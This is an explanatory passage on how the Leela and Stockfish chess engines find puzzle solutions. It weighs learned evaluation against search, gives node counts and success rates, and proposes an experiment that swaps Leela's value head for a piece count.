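Leela's success on the forgotten puzzles comes mostly from learned evaluation. Looking one move ahead, the value head already rates the solution above the policy's top move in 97.0 per cent of the puzzles, so the search mainly has to reach the position after the solution move. Chess positions typically have 30 to 40 legal moves, so visiting each move once would reach that position within about 40 nodes. Leela's normal search solves only 78.3 per cent of the puzzles with 32 nodes because it spends most of those nodes on moves with higher priors.

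The self-play search tries every move at the start. It misses 0.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles with a median of 861 visits, while the normal search misses 2.2 per cent with 800 nodes. Other settings differ too, but the early visits to every move probably account for part of the gap. Trying every move throughout the tree would require another 30 to 40 evaluations for each new position, and Leela's network is too slow for that. The policy makes deep search practical, but it delays the discovery of sacrifices it underrates.

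Stockfish's speed gives it an advantage in long forced wins such as Plaskett's puzzle, where finding the win depends mostly on search because the value head gives almost no help until the checkmate is close. After a real sacrifice, there may be no forced win for either engine to find. More search can rule out immediate refutations, but the engine still needs a learned evaluation to estimate whether the compensation is worth the material.

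Sandmann and colleagues changed the source of the priors and kept the value head. The opposite experiment would measure the learned evaluation's contribution more directly. Researchers could keep Leela's policy and search, replace the value head with a simple piece count, and see how many more nodes the engine needs to solve the same puzzles. A piece count would rate most sacrifices as losing until the search won the material back or reached checkmate.
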